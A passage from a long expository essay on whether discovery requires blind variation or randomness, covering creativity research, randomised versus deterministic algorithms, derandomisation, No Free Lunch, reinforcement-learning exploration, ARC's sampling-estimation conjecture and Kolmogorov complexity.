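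The formula also barely distinguishes ignorance from mistaken confidence. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) separate them, and define a creative outcome as one whose usefulness seemed implausible beforehand. They give the example of continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and other scientists at first disbelieved. His critics had information, but it misled them, just as Yudkowsky's engineer was misled by near-certainty that a vehicle should not be on fire. Partial sight can therefore make a search slower. If the grandfather's code is not a year after all, the woman with the suitcase will waste her first 100 tries and need about 5,050 on average instead of 5,000. She loses little because she will eventually try the other codes, but a scientist who is sure that continents don't move may never return to the idea.

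### Few ideas, well chosen

In *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2011), the psychologist Liane Gabora argues, against Campbell, that people produce a few candidates intelligently, whereas natural selection needs many variants because any given one is unlikely to help. Her explanation is that human memory stores experiences in overlapping patterns, so one thing can remind a person of another with shared features, even if they have never noticed the connection. Someone thinking about a problem will therefore tend to remember things that bear on it.

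If one person has ten independent ideas, each with a one in five chance of working, at least one will succeed about 89 per cent of the time. If another person has 10,000 independent ideas, each with a one in 10,000 chance, at least one will succeed about 63 per cent of the time. The first person still needs some luck, but less of it, and has a thousandth as many ideas to test.

Gabora and Simonton also disagree about Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, his painting of the bombing of a Basque town. Picasso numbered and dated 45 of them. Simonton took 79 figures from the sketches and asked people to put them in the order that best showed progress towards the finished painting. They largely agreed with one another, but their order did not match the order in which Picasso drew them. One sketch, for instance, shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder that is not in the painting. Simonton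 concluded that Picasso had been trying things without knowing where they would lead.

Gabora replies that an abandoned sketch may still have advanced Picasso's thinking. Drawing the ladder could have shown him what he wanted from the mother, and so changed how he judged the next attempt. He was also working on several parts of the painting at once, and switching between them can look like a step backwards. Her reply makes the sketches poor evidence of blindness, but they are also poor evidence of foresight, since Picasso had to draw the ladder to find out that he didn't want it.

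Her wider objection is that natural selection can't explain a change if the variation already leans in that direction. This counts against treating creativity as Darwinian evolution, and Simonton has since given up that comparison. He now says his earlier work wrongly added both Darwin and randomness to Campbell's theory.

### Hypotheses that respond to a problem

The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard objected to the comparison with evolution for a different reason. In *Computational Philosophy of Science* (1988), he argued that scientists arrive at hypotheses largely by *abduction*, reasoning from a puzzling fact to something that would explain it. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever thinks of measles because measles would cause both. The problem helps to produce the hypothesis, whereas mutations do not respond to a problem in this way, as the fluctuation test showed.

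Campbell's fifth step suggests a reply, since the doctor's knowledge of measles came from earlier trials. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner gives a reason to doubt that this makes the doctor's guess like variation in evolution. Past selection biases evolution too, so a lineage that has evolved wings is unlikely to grow arms in their place. But that bias is not a response to the organism's current problem, whereas the doctor's guess is a response to the problem at hand.

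Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, traces much of the dispute to the word "blind". She uses *coupling* to mean the degree to which the factors that decide whether an idea will succeed also influence whether it arises. Biologists call variation blind, or undirected, only if there is no coupling. Campbell, who eventually took "blind" to mean "unjustified", called variation blind unless coupling was complete, so that success was guaranteed. Almost every scientific hypothesis lies between these extremes, so Campbell can call it blind and Thagard can call it guided without disagreeing about how the scientist thought of it. Kronfeldner concludes that the two sides accept the same facts and differ over whether to describe them in Darwinian terms.

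Her diagnosis explains why the dispute has lasted so long, but the amount of coupling strongly affects how much luck a searcher needs. Kruel's "dumb luck" is ambiguous in the same way as Campbell's "blind", since both can describe any searcher who is not certain to succeed.

### Seeing part of the way

In *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture* (2025), Arne Dietrich, a neuroscientist at the American University of Beirut, places three processes on a scale by how blind they are. Biological evolution is at the blind end. Learning a known skill is at the other end, because the learner can compare each attempt with a target and correct the error. Human creativity lies in between. Dietrich points to studies comparing experts with novices, in which the experts' guesses already reflect the nature of the problem, but if experts could see the whole way to a solution, they wouldn't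 need to think creatively.

Dietrich compares the two ends of the scale to two rock climbers. The first climber on a new route must find by trial and error which moves lead upwards. The second has a rope from above, which guarantees a way to the top. He admits that this is too simple, and a real first climber does not choose moves at random. She can see a crack above her, judge from other climbs that it will probably hold her hand, and plan two moves ahead.

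This is close to Dietrich's account of how people gain partial sight when they search for something unknown. The brain constantly predicts what will happen next. When a person meets a new problem, he suggests, the brain imagines a possible solution and uses it as a provisional target. The person can then work towards it, notice where the result differs from the prediction, and adjust. The target also gives them a reason to keep an intermediate step that is useless by itself, which helps them cross fitness valleys. Each attempt adds to what the person knows, so the next prediction may be better and the search may become more sighted as it goes on.

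Dietrich's account answers the strong version of Meno's puzzle better than Campbell's does. People can look for something they don't know by guessing what it might be like and then finding out how wrong they were. But their predictions are reliable only to the extent that the new ground resembles the old. The climber's judgement comes from other rock, so it would be less reliable on ice. Where the new ground is nothing like the old, her predictions are no better than blind guesses, and may be worse if she trusts them.

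### When scientists do their best work

If researchers could predict well which projects would succeed, we might expect them to get better at choosing projects as they gain experience. Data on careers offer a partial test. In the 1980s Simonton proposed that the share of a person's works that succeed does not depend on how many works the person produces, which he later called the *equal-odds rule*. If so, a scientist who writes 100 papers should have about twice as many important papers and about twice as many failures as a similar scientist who writes 50.

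Several researchers have since challenged the rule, and Simonton no longer regards it as a test of Campbell's theory. Campbell was writing about single thoughts, but a published paper contains many thoughts that its author has already selected, and other people decide whether it is a success. Simonton still expects people who produce more to have more successes, but he now sees no reason why the proportion of their work that succeeds should stay constant.

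In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues examined where a scientist's most cited paper falls in the order of their publications. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. For someone with 50 papers, the chance that it was the first was about one in 50, the same as the chance that it was the last. The researchers found the same pattern in other sciences.

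In terms of age, however, a physicist's most cited paper tends to come in the earlier decades of a career. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers but kept the publication dates. The shuffled careers showed the same early peak. Physicists publish more papers in those years, so their most cited paper is more likely to be one of them.

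But luck alone could not explain all the data. Physicists with one very successful paper also did better on the rest of their work, even after accounting for the number of papers, which would not happen if every physicist drew citation counts from the same lottery. Sinatra and colleagues therefore treated the citations of each paper as a product, *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays roughly the same throughout a career, and *p* is a new draw of luck for every paper (unrelated to Simonton's *p*). If three papers have luck values of 1, 3 and 30, a scientist with a *Q* of 2 gets 2, 6 and 60 citations, and one with a *Q* of 6 gets 6, 18 and 180.

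Luck varied far more than *Q*. On a logarithmic scale, where the product becomes a sum, the variance was roughly 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for *Q*, so luck accounts for about four-fifths of the differences between papers. A paper one standard deviation luckier than usual receives about 2.6 times as many citations, while a scientist whose *Q* is one standard deviation above usual receives about 1.6 times as many per paper.

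But "luck" in this model means everything that differs between one scientist's papers, including how good the idea was. A physicist may have known which of her papers was the best before she submitted it. The random position of the biggest success among a scientist's papers shows only that it does not depend on how many papers came before. It does not show that experience is useless. Each paper has to go beyond what other physicists already know, so an experienced researcher may be more capable and still find her problems just as hard.

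The differences in *Q* are a bigger problem for Kruel's argument. Since *Q* applies to each paper, a higher *Q* can't result from making more attempts, and an effect of ability with the number of attempts held constant would count against his second step. *Q* may partly reflect reputation, money or a popular field, all of which attract citations. But the sample contains only trained physicists, who share most of their knowledge and methods, and none of them searches blindly. A program that combined symbols at random would hardly ever produce a readable sentence, let alone a physics paper, so comparing physicists only with one another leaves out most of what knowledge contributes.

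## Does a searcher that can reason ever need randomness?

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in the document that gave artificial intelligence its name. The last topic on their list was randomness and creativity. They conjectured that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking because it contains some randomness, which intuition has to guide, as it does in an educated guess or a hunch. They called the conjecture attractive but clearly incomplete. It leaves open how much of the success is due to the randomness and how much to the intuition.

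Five years earlier, Alan Turing had answered Ada Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything. In the same paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he wrote that it was probably wise to give a learning machine a random element. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, for example, a searcher could count up from 51 or pick numbers at random. Random picking needs no record of earlier tries, though it may repeat some of them, while counting up may begin with a long stretch that contains no solution. Turing favoured random picking for learning because he expected that many different forms of behaviour would satisfy a machine's teacher.

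In his own example, random picking does worse than counting up. The only solution is 81 (8 + 1 = 9, and 9² = 81). Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, whereas random picking from the 149 candidates takes 149 tries on average. Reasoning beats both methods, because the answer has to be a perfect square and 81 is the second of only seven in the range.

Turing also compared educating a machine with evolution and expected education to be faster. He argued that an experimenter does not have to wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. This argument is consistent with his advice about the random element if randomness is used only for choices that reasoning cannot settle.

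### Two locks

Yudkowsky (2008) denies that randomness contributes anything even to those choices. *Worse Than Random* describes a push-button lock with 20 numbers and a four-number code, which makes 160,000 combinations. If a program keeps entering 0-0-0-0 after that code has failed, it will never open the lock. Entering random combinations instead will eventually open it, so randomness seems to have supplied something useful.

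But the first program was bad because it ignored what it could have learned from its first try. A program that counts up never repeats a failed combination and needs about 80,000 tries on average, while the random program sometimes repeats itself and needs 160,000. If the code changed every second, trying 0-0-0-0 every time would work as well as trying random combinations.

The second lock in *Worse Than Random* has a dial with a tolerance of two in either direction, so that 20-45-35 opens a lock set to 22-44-33. Now take a smaller dial with the same tolerance, which has 40 numbers arranged in a circle and a code of three. Three methods then compare like this:

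| Method | Average tries on the push-button lock | Average tries on the dial lock |
|---|---|---|
| Count up through every combination | about 80,000 | about 25,800 |
| Enter random combinations, with repeats | 160,000 | 512 |
| Enter only every fifth number | not suitable, as the lock has no tolerance | about 256 |

Counting up does badly on the dial because most of the combinations it tries hardly differ from ones that just failed. Random combinations are spread out, so they do about fifty times better. A searcher who knows about the tolerance can do better still by trying only every fifth number, which leaves 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations to go through without repeats.

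Yudkowsky generalizes from such cases that randomness can improve a method only if some step of the method does worse than random, and that someone who knows which step is at fault can design a better method without randomness. The dial lock also shows the limits of this advice. A searcher who has never heard of tolerance doesn't know that counting up is a bad idea, and random combinations would save her about 25,000 tries even if she never found out why. She doesn't need true randomness, though, because a fixed but thoroughly shuffled list would help just as much. The benefit comes from trying combinations in an order with no pattern that could clash with the lock.

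Many practical search programs combine knowledge with randomness. In *hill-climbing*, a program starts with one candidate, looks at similar ones, called neighbours, and moves to a better one if there is one. This relies on good candidates often having good neighbours. If four neighbours score 60, 55, 52 and 40, a program might give them probabilities of 80, 10, 9 and 1 per cent, then choose one with a pseudo-random draw. Language models usually choose words in the same two stages. Yudkowsky points out that if the program performs badly, the programmer adjusts the formula behind the probabilities rather than looking for a more random source of numbers.

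The same essay responds to Kruel's suggestion that noise in the brain helps people discover things. In its example, a simple artificial neural network sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones, and puts the probability that the next card will be blue at 90 per cent. Its programmer mixes in extra cards of random colours until the prediction falls to 70 per cent. The noise helps only because the network was drawing too strong a conclusion from each card. Correcting that fault directly would be better. If the cards came in a regular sequence of seven blue and three red, the noise could also hide the sequence.

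In the same way, a distracting thought might help a scientist who is too sure that continents don't move. She would do better to become less sure, but overconfident people rarely know which of their beliefs to doubt. Noise could then be an easy way to offset her overconfidence without her having to identify the mistaken belief.

### An average cannot beat its best member

Under certain conditions, Yudkowsky's position has a short proof. Suppose the searcher knows how likely each version of the problem is, and the problem does not change in response to the searcher's method. A randomised strategy is then a lottery over deterministic ones, because once the coins have landed the searcher simply follows instructions. If the lottery picks strategy *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and that strategy takes *T*ᵢ tries on average, the randomised strategy takes

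*q*₁*T*₁ + *q*₂*T*₂ + *q*₃*T*₃ + …

tries on average. A weighted average cannot be smaller than the smallest number in it, so at least one of the deterministic strategies does as well as the lottery or better. If one method takes 40 tries and another takes 60, tossing a coin between them takes 50, and the searcher should just use the first.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in the dispute, accepts this proof. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who sides with Aaronson, calls it "pretty iron-clad" in *The Power of Noise* (2014). Both dispute how often its conditions hold. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had made a stronger claim, that for every randomised method there is a better one without randomness that "requires more thought". The proof shows only that a method at least as good exists, not how to find it or how much thought that might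 take.

Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) tests the idea on a case where a textbook result seems to contradict it. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from several other programs, called experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm gives the answer with more weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. With *n* experts, the best of which makes *m* mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *n*) mistakes. A randomised version answers "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*. With 16 experts, the best of which makes 10 mistakes, the limit falls from about 34 to about 19.

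These limits apply to the worst possible series of questions, which only an opponent who could predict the algorithm's answers would be likely to choose. Yudkowsky imagines giving this opponent a copy of the random numbers the algorithm is about to use. The algorithm makes the same predictions as before, but the proof of the improved limit no longer works, so the improvement came from keeping the numbers secret.

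He predicts that on ordinary data, where nobody is trying to fool the algorithm, the version without randomness will do better. For example, suppose you bet on the colour of cards that come in random order, and 70 per cent of them are blue. You win 70 per cent of the time if you always bet on blue, but only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time if you randomly bet on blue 70 per cent of the time and on red otherwise.

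### Opponents, bad patterns and fair tests

Aaronson's side of the argument starts from problems where the worst case matters. Suppose 50 of 100 boxes contain a prize, and a searcher opens them one at a time until she finds one. If she opens them in a fixed order and the person hiding the prizes knows it, he will put the prizes in the last 50 boxes, and she will need 51 openings. If she shuffles the order after he has hidden them, she will need 101/51 openings on average, or about 2, wherever the prizes are. She could still open all 50 empty boxes first, but the chance is about one in 10²⁹.

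Both sides can cite this example. If someone places the prizes at random, the fixed order also takes about two openings on average, as the proof about averages implies. Randomness helps only against someone who can predict the order, and a pseudo-random order works equally well as long as that person can't guess the seed. But Steinhardt objects to Yudkowsky's description of such an opponent as an adversarial superintelligence. Someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better player can break even on average by choosing at random. Random play won't let them win more often than they lose, though, and the aim of a search is to find something good.

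A searcher's habits can happen to match a pattern in the problem in a way that slows the search, even though nature does not deliberately hide discoveries. Steinhardt mentions a sorting method called *quicksort* as an example. It picks one item from a list, divides the others into those that come before it and those that come after it, and repeats this on both parts. If the program always picks the first item and the list is already in order, each pick removes only one item, and sorting 1,000 names takes 499,500 comparisons. If the program picks at random, the expected number is about 11,000, whatever the order of the list. People often give programs lists that are already sorted, so the bad case is common even though nobody intends it.

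A programmer who knows this can tell the program to pick the middle item. Steinhardt replies that programmers usually write a sorting routine for other people, whose lists they will never see. If the routine worked well only for lists from a particular probability distribution, every program that used it would have to guarantee that distribution. He therefore considers it good engineering to plan for the worst case, even when a deterministic routine would be better for someone who knew exactly which lists to expect.

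His most relevant example for unknown unknowns is testing an idea. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training course raises people's earnings. If people choose whether to take it, the more ambitious ones, who might have earned more anyway, may sign up. If the researchers allocate places by lottery, the two groups will on average be equal in ambition and in every other respect, including ones nobody has thought of. To design an equally trustworthy allocation by reasoning alone, the researchers would need some idea of what those other factors are, but trials are often meant to study something researchers know very little about.

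The proof about averages still applies if the researchers can state how probable every possible hidden factor is. In practice they can't, so randomness makes the evaluator more reliable here. Again, the lottery could be pseudo-random, provided the seed is unrelated to the people in the trial. The lottery doesn't help the researchers choose which course to test.

### Computing without coin tosses

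A good deterministic method may exist but take too long to run. Computer scientists study this problem by asking whether P equals BPP. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *BPP* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program using random bits can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error on every input. Running such a program many times and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as needed. If P equals BPP, fast deterministic programs can solve every yes-or-no problem that fast randomised programs can.

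For many years, testing whether a large number is prime was the standard example of a problem that might need randomness to be solved quickly. The Miller–Rabin test picks a random number and uses it to look for evidence that the large number is not prime. If the large number isn't prime, at least three-quarters of the possible picks will reveal this, so the chance that 20 picks all miss it is less than one in a trillion. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test only in 2002, and the random test is still faster in practice.

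Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that P equals BPP if certain problems are hard enough. Their argument for removing randomness, or *derandomisation*, works roughly like this:

1. Take a problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, but that no circuit of less than exponential size can solve.
2. Use the answers to this problem to stretch a short seed into a long string of bits. The difficulty of the problem ensures that no program of the relevant speed can tell the string from random bits.
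3. Count the possible seeds. A 20-bit seed, for instance, has only about a million possible values, and the number of seeds remains polynomial as the input gets longer.
4. Run the randomised program once with the string from each seed, and take the majority answer.

If the program gave noticeably different results on these strings than on truly random bits, it could be used to tell the two apart, which step 2 rules out. The final procedure uses no randomness. Most complexity theorists believe that such hard problems exist, but nobody has proved it. Even if P equals BPP, a deterministic program may be much slower than the randomised one, because a polynomial slowdown can still be large.

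Steinhardt points out that this kind of proof would hardly vindicate Jaynes, because the deterministic program would succeed by using numbers that look random, not by reasoning carefully about which inputs are likely. That is a fair objection to the idea that more thought always replaces randomness, but the proof still suggests that fast computation doesn't need *true* randomness. The result is also consistent with the example of the boxes, because the searcher there can learn about the contents only by opening boxes, whereas the proof by Impagliazzo and Wigderson applies to problems that come with a complete description.

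Mathematicians also use randomness to prove that something exists, a technique called the *probabilistic method*. Suppose a line connects every pair of 100 people, and we want to colour each line red or blue so that no group of ten people has all its lines in the same colour. There are about 17.3 trillion groups of ten, and each contains 45 lines. If coin tosses decide the colours, the chance that a given group ends up in one colour is 2/2⁴⁵, or about one in 17.6 trillion. The expected number of single-colour groups is therefore about 0.98. If every colouring had at least one such group, the expected number would be at least 1, so some colouring has none.

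This proof requires no actual coin tosses, and it can be turned into a deterministic procedure. Someone goes through the 4,950 lines one at a time. For each line, she calculates the expected number of one-colour groups if the line is red and if it is blue, assuming that coin tosses decide all the remaining lines. She chooses the colour with the lower number. The expected number starts at 0.98 and never rises, because before each choice it is the average of the two options, and the lower option cannot exceed the average. Once every line is coloured, the expected number is the actual number of one-colour groups, which must be zero because it is a whole number below 1.

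Keeping track of 17.3 trillion groups takes a great deal of calculation, whereas tossing coins is easy. The example supports Jaynes, since the method without randomness works but requires more thought. It also supports Steinhardt's view that mathematicians would lose a lot if they stopped thinking in terms of randomness. They can reason about random colourings without making one.

### No free lunch

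In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the *No Free Lunch* theorem for search, which seems to show that reasoning can't beat chance. If we average over every possible way of assigning values to the candidates, all methods that never repeat a candidate perform equally well. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever a searcher finds in the first two boxes, the third contains a prize in half of the arrangements that remain possible, so what she has found can't help her choose.

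François Chollet, a software engineer known for the machine-learning library Keras, used the theorem in an essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems, and that general intelligence therefore does not exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world does not contain all possible problems in equal measure. The reply also quotes Aaronson, who sided with Yudkowsky on this point and thought that citing the theorem to show the limits of AI was not a promising sign.

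MIRI's main example is a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, *Laplace's rule of succession* gives the next toss a probability of heads of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). This estimate starts at one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about two-thirds. If the coin really lands heads 73 per cent of the time, a few hundred tosses will bring the estimate close to that figure. If the coin is fair, the estimate soon settles near one half, and the rule loses very little. By contrast, someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely will still give heads a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row.

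This answers Chollet's use of the theorem, and it also means the theorem can't be used to support Kruel. In a world where every assignment of values was equally likely, the offspring of a successful organism would be no more likely to survive than an organism with a random genome, so evolution would fail too. Both evolution and reasoning work because similar candidates tend to have similar value.

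In MIRI's example, Laplace's rule starts with no information about the coin's bias and estimates it from the tosses. A searcher can therefore enter a new field knowing nothing about it and learn from the results, but it can only learn the kinds of regularities it is able to detect. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule will keep giving odds of roughly 50–50, while a person will notice the pattern within a few tosses. An unknown unknown may be a regularity that a searcher's rules cannot express, in which case more data would not reveal it.

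### Exploring with and without a memory

A searcher in a new field still has to decide what to try before it has any results. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards and penalties, call this the exploration problem. Many programs explore by sometimes choosing an action at random, which is called undirected exploration. Steven Whitehead showed in 1991 that the time this takes can grow exponentially with the distance to the goal. In *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Sebastian Thrun compared undirected exploration with directed exploration, in which a program uses a record of its experience to choose where to look next.

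An explorer has to move through a chain of 20 steps to reach a reward. At each position it can choose one of two actions. One moves it to the next position, and the other sends it back to the start. An explorer that chooses at random has to make the right choice 20 times in a row, which takes an average of 2²¹ − 2, or 2,097,150, actions.

Suppose another explorer records the result of every action and never repeats a mistake. In the worst case, its first choice at every new position is wrong. The mistake at the first position uses one action. The mistake at the second uses two, because the explorer has to walk back there first, and so on up to 20. The mistakes take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 actions, and the final walk to the reward takes another 20, which makes 230. If half of its first choices are right, it needs about 125.

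The explorer with the notebook is as blind as the other one at each new position, since nothing there suggests which action is better. It can always try the left-hand action first, without any randomness. It does better than the other explorer because it has a memory. Evolution keeps no such record, a disadvantage Turing noticed in 1950 when he asked how it could keep track of the genetic combinations it had already tried. Genomes preserve past successes but contain no list of failures, so the same harmful mutations arise again and again.

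Real problems are harder than the chain. The same action may have different results each time, so the explorer has to repeat an action before ruling anything out. In a large world, the explorer may also never be in exactly the same situation twice, and a record then helps only if the explorer can judge which past situations resemble the present one. But exploring with a record can be much faster than exploring at random. Each additional step in the chain doubles the time random exploration takes, whereas the worst case with a record grows only with about the square of the chain's length.

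### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has formulated a conjecture from the suspicion that reasoning can always replace random trials. The conjecture concerns the average output of a neural network over many possible inputs. Researchers usually estimate this average by *sampling*, which means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. But if the network causes a disaster on one input in a billion billion, sampling is very unlikely to find it.

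ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how understanding could help. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate the disaster's probability. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

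ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every type of network. Under this *matching sampling principle*, there should be an estimator that takes about as long as sampling and is at least as accurate on average. The estimator may use an explanation of the network's structure that is about as long as the list of the network's parameters. It must also be *mechanistic*, which loosely means that it deduces the average from the structure instead of assuming that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of this word. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, the estimator must work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

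The best evidence so far comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks whose weights are random numbers. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its mean, spread and finer details of its shape, without running the network on any input. In networks 256 units wide, it outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling.

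The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, Wu and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 per cent. That many samples would most likely have included no examples of the event. This comparison counts computing operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had tried to make it run efficiently. Extending the method to trained networks is still the important open problem, because training creates structure that the method does not track.

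An open contest shows that sampling is still hard to beat. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited programmers to improve on these methods, and the best entries in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase, the organisers widened the networks from 256 to 1,024 units and cut their depth from 32 layers to 16, to give alternatives to sampling a better chance. Entries close on 17 October 2026.

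Wu and colleagues explain the intuition behind the conjecture by saying that blind checking should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. The conjecture itself is about estimating an average rather than searching, and the estimator starts with a complete description of the network, which someone looking for an unknown unknown doesn't have. The conjecture also allows random choices. An overview by one ARC researcher uses the example of estimating whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. A mechanistic estimator may pick the numbers it examines at random, as long as it does not assume that the others are like them. Under the main version of the principle, a suitable explanation only has to exist, and finding it would itself be a search.

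## Can a deterministic process produce anything new?

If a searcher uses no randomness, its program and input fully determine its results, which seems to leave no room for anything new. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace raised this worry in 1843 in *Notes by the Translator*, which accompanied her translation of an article about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Babbage designed the engine as a general-purpose mechanical computer but never finished building it. Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the full passage, which Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reprints, she also expected the engine to influence science indirectly, because arranging formulae for it would show mathematicians many subjects in a new light.

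Turing (1950) argued that a general-purpose computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other digital machine, so if any such machine could originate something, Babbage's engine could too. This doesn't show that any machine can. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything "really new" by saying that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow out of what he was taught. He also reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had predicted their behavior too hastily. But surprise depends on the observer, as it did for Yudkowsky's engineers.

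Turing's best reply was that people mistakenly assume that someone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, and so conclude that merely working out consequences has no value. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially likely to make this mistake. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. The program fixed every output in advance, but Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

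Mathematics has many such cases. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The question stayed open for about sixty years. In 1996 a program by William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and found a proof that they do. The answer had always followed from the equations, but nobody had known it.

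### Can a machine outdo its designer?

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby considered a sharper form of Lovelace's objection, that a machine built to select good solutions can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can't do more than he can. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, a paper in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* of his collected writings, Ashby compared this to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could amplify a man's strength, because no machine gives out more work than someone puts in. But a stoker now drives a whole factory by shovelling coal. He does so in two stages, using a little energy to release a lot.

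Selection can also work in two stages. In Ashby's example, a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green. Choosing between two options takes one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which takes log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits. Both selected Green, but the secretary selected him from a much larger set. In the same way, a designer can specify a test that a good solution must pass, and a machine can then search possibilities the designer has never considered for one that passes.

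Ashby had built a machine that worked like this, the Homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a needle that was supposed to stay near the centre. When the needles strayed, the machine kept changing the settings inside the units until the needles were stable. The settings came from a table of random numbers, which supplied about 300,000 combinations. Ashby had not worked out which would succeed.

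He thought people admire geniuses for generating new ideas, which is easy, when they should admire them for selecting good ones. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, spell out any given equation of 13 symbols more than 100,000 times a second, but they also spell out all the false equations of that length. A child who learns mathematics gets better at selecting equations and stops writing down false ones, and so produces less than before.

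Ashby suggested connecting a machine to a noisy vacuum tube, so that nobody could say its variety came from the designer. But his Homeostat worked with a printed table of random numbers, so, like evolution, it didn't need true randomness. In an earlier paper on whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer, Ashby argued that a machine that learns from experience can show more design than its builder gave it, because the environment contributes the rest.

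### What a short program can print

*Kolmogorov complexity* gives a precise measure of how much a machine gets from its designer. The complexity of an object, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then stops. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. The first million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because such a list usually has no description much shorter than itself.

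Few strings can be produced by a program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than *n*. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can have a description that much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language makes little difference, since a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another.

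Now suppose a deterministic program *p* receives an input *x* and prints *y*. Anyone can build a single program that prints *y* by joining three parts: the shortest program that prints *x*, the program *p*, and a fixed instruction to run *p* on *x*. The shortest program for *y* cannot be longer than this one, so

*K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*x*) + length of *p* + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the fixed instruction. A program of 8,000 bits that starts from a 64-bit seed can therefore never print anything with a complexity much above 8,064 bits, even if it prints enough to fill a library. If the program runs forever and somebody stops it after *t* steps, a full description of its output must also include *t*, which adds a little more than log₂ *t* bits. That is only about 40 bits for a trillion steps.

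This looks like a proof that Lovelace was right, and true randomness can indeed do something that a deterministic program can't. A machine that tosses a million coins can print an object with a complexity of a million bits, however short its program is. But most of what it prints will be noise. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of an object's shortest description, and a page of random letters takes a longer description than a page of Shakespeare.

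The bound also applies to a program's whole output, not to each item within it. A program of a few lines can print every possible binary string in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. It eventually prints every theorem, blueprint and poem that anyone could write down. The whole list has a short description, but most of the strings in it don't, because specifying a string's position in the list usually takes about as many bits as the string itself.

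A description can use a test instead of an address. "The first string on the list that is a valid proof of this theorem" completely describes a proof, and it is short if the theorem and the rules of proof are short. So the bound doesn't prevent a deterministic machine from solving a problem that has a brief, exact test, but it does prevent the machine from working out facts that neither its program nor its input contains. The woman with the suitcase can't work out which of the 10,000 codes her grandfather chose just by thinking. She has to get those 13.3 bits from outside, by trying codes on the catch or by finding a letter.

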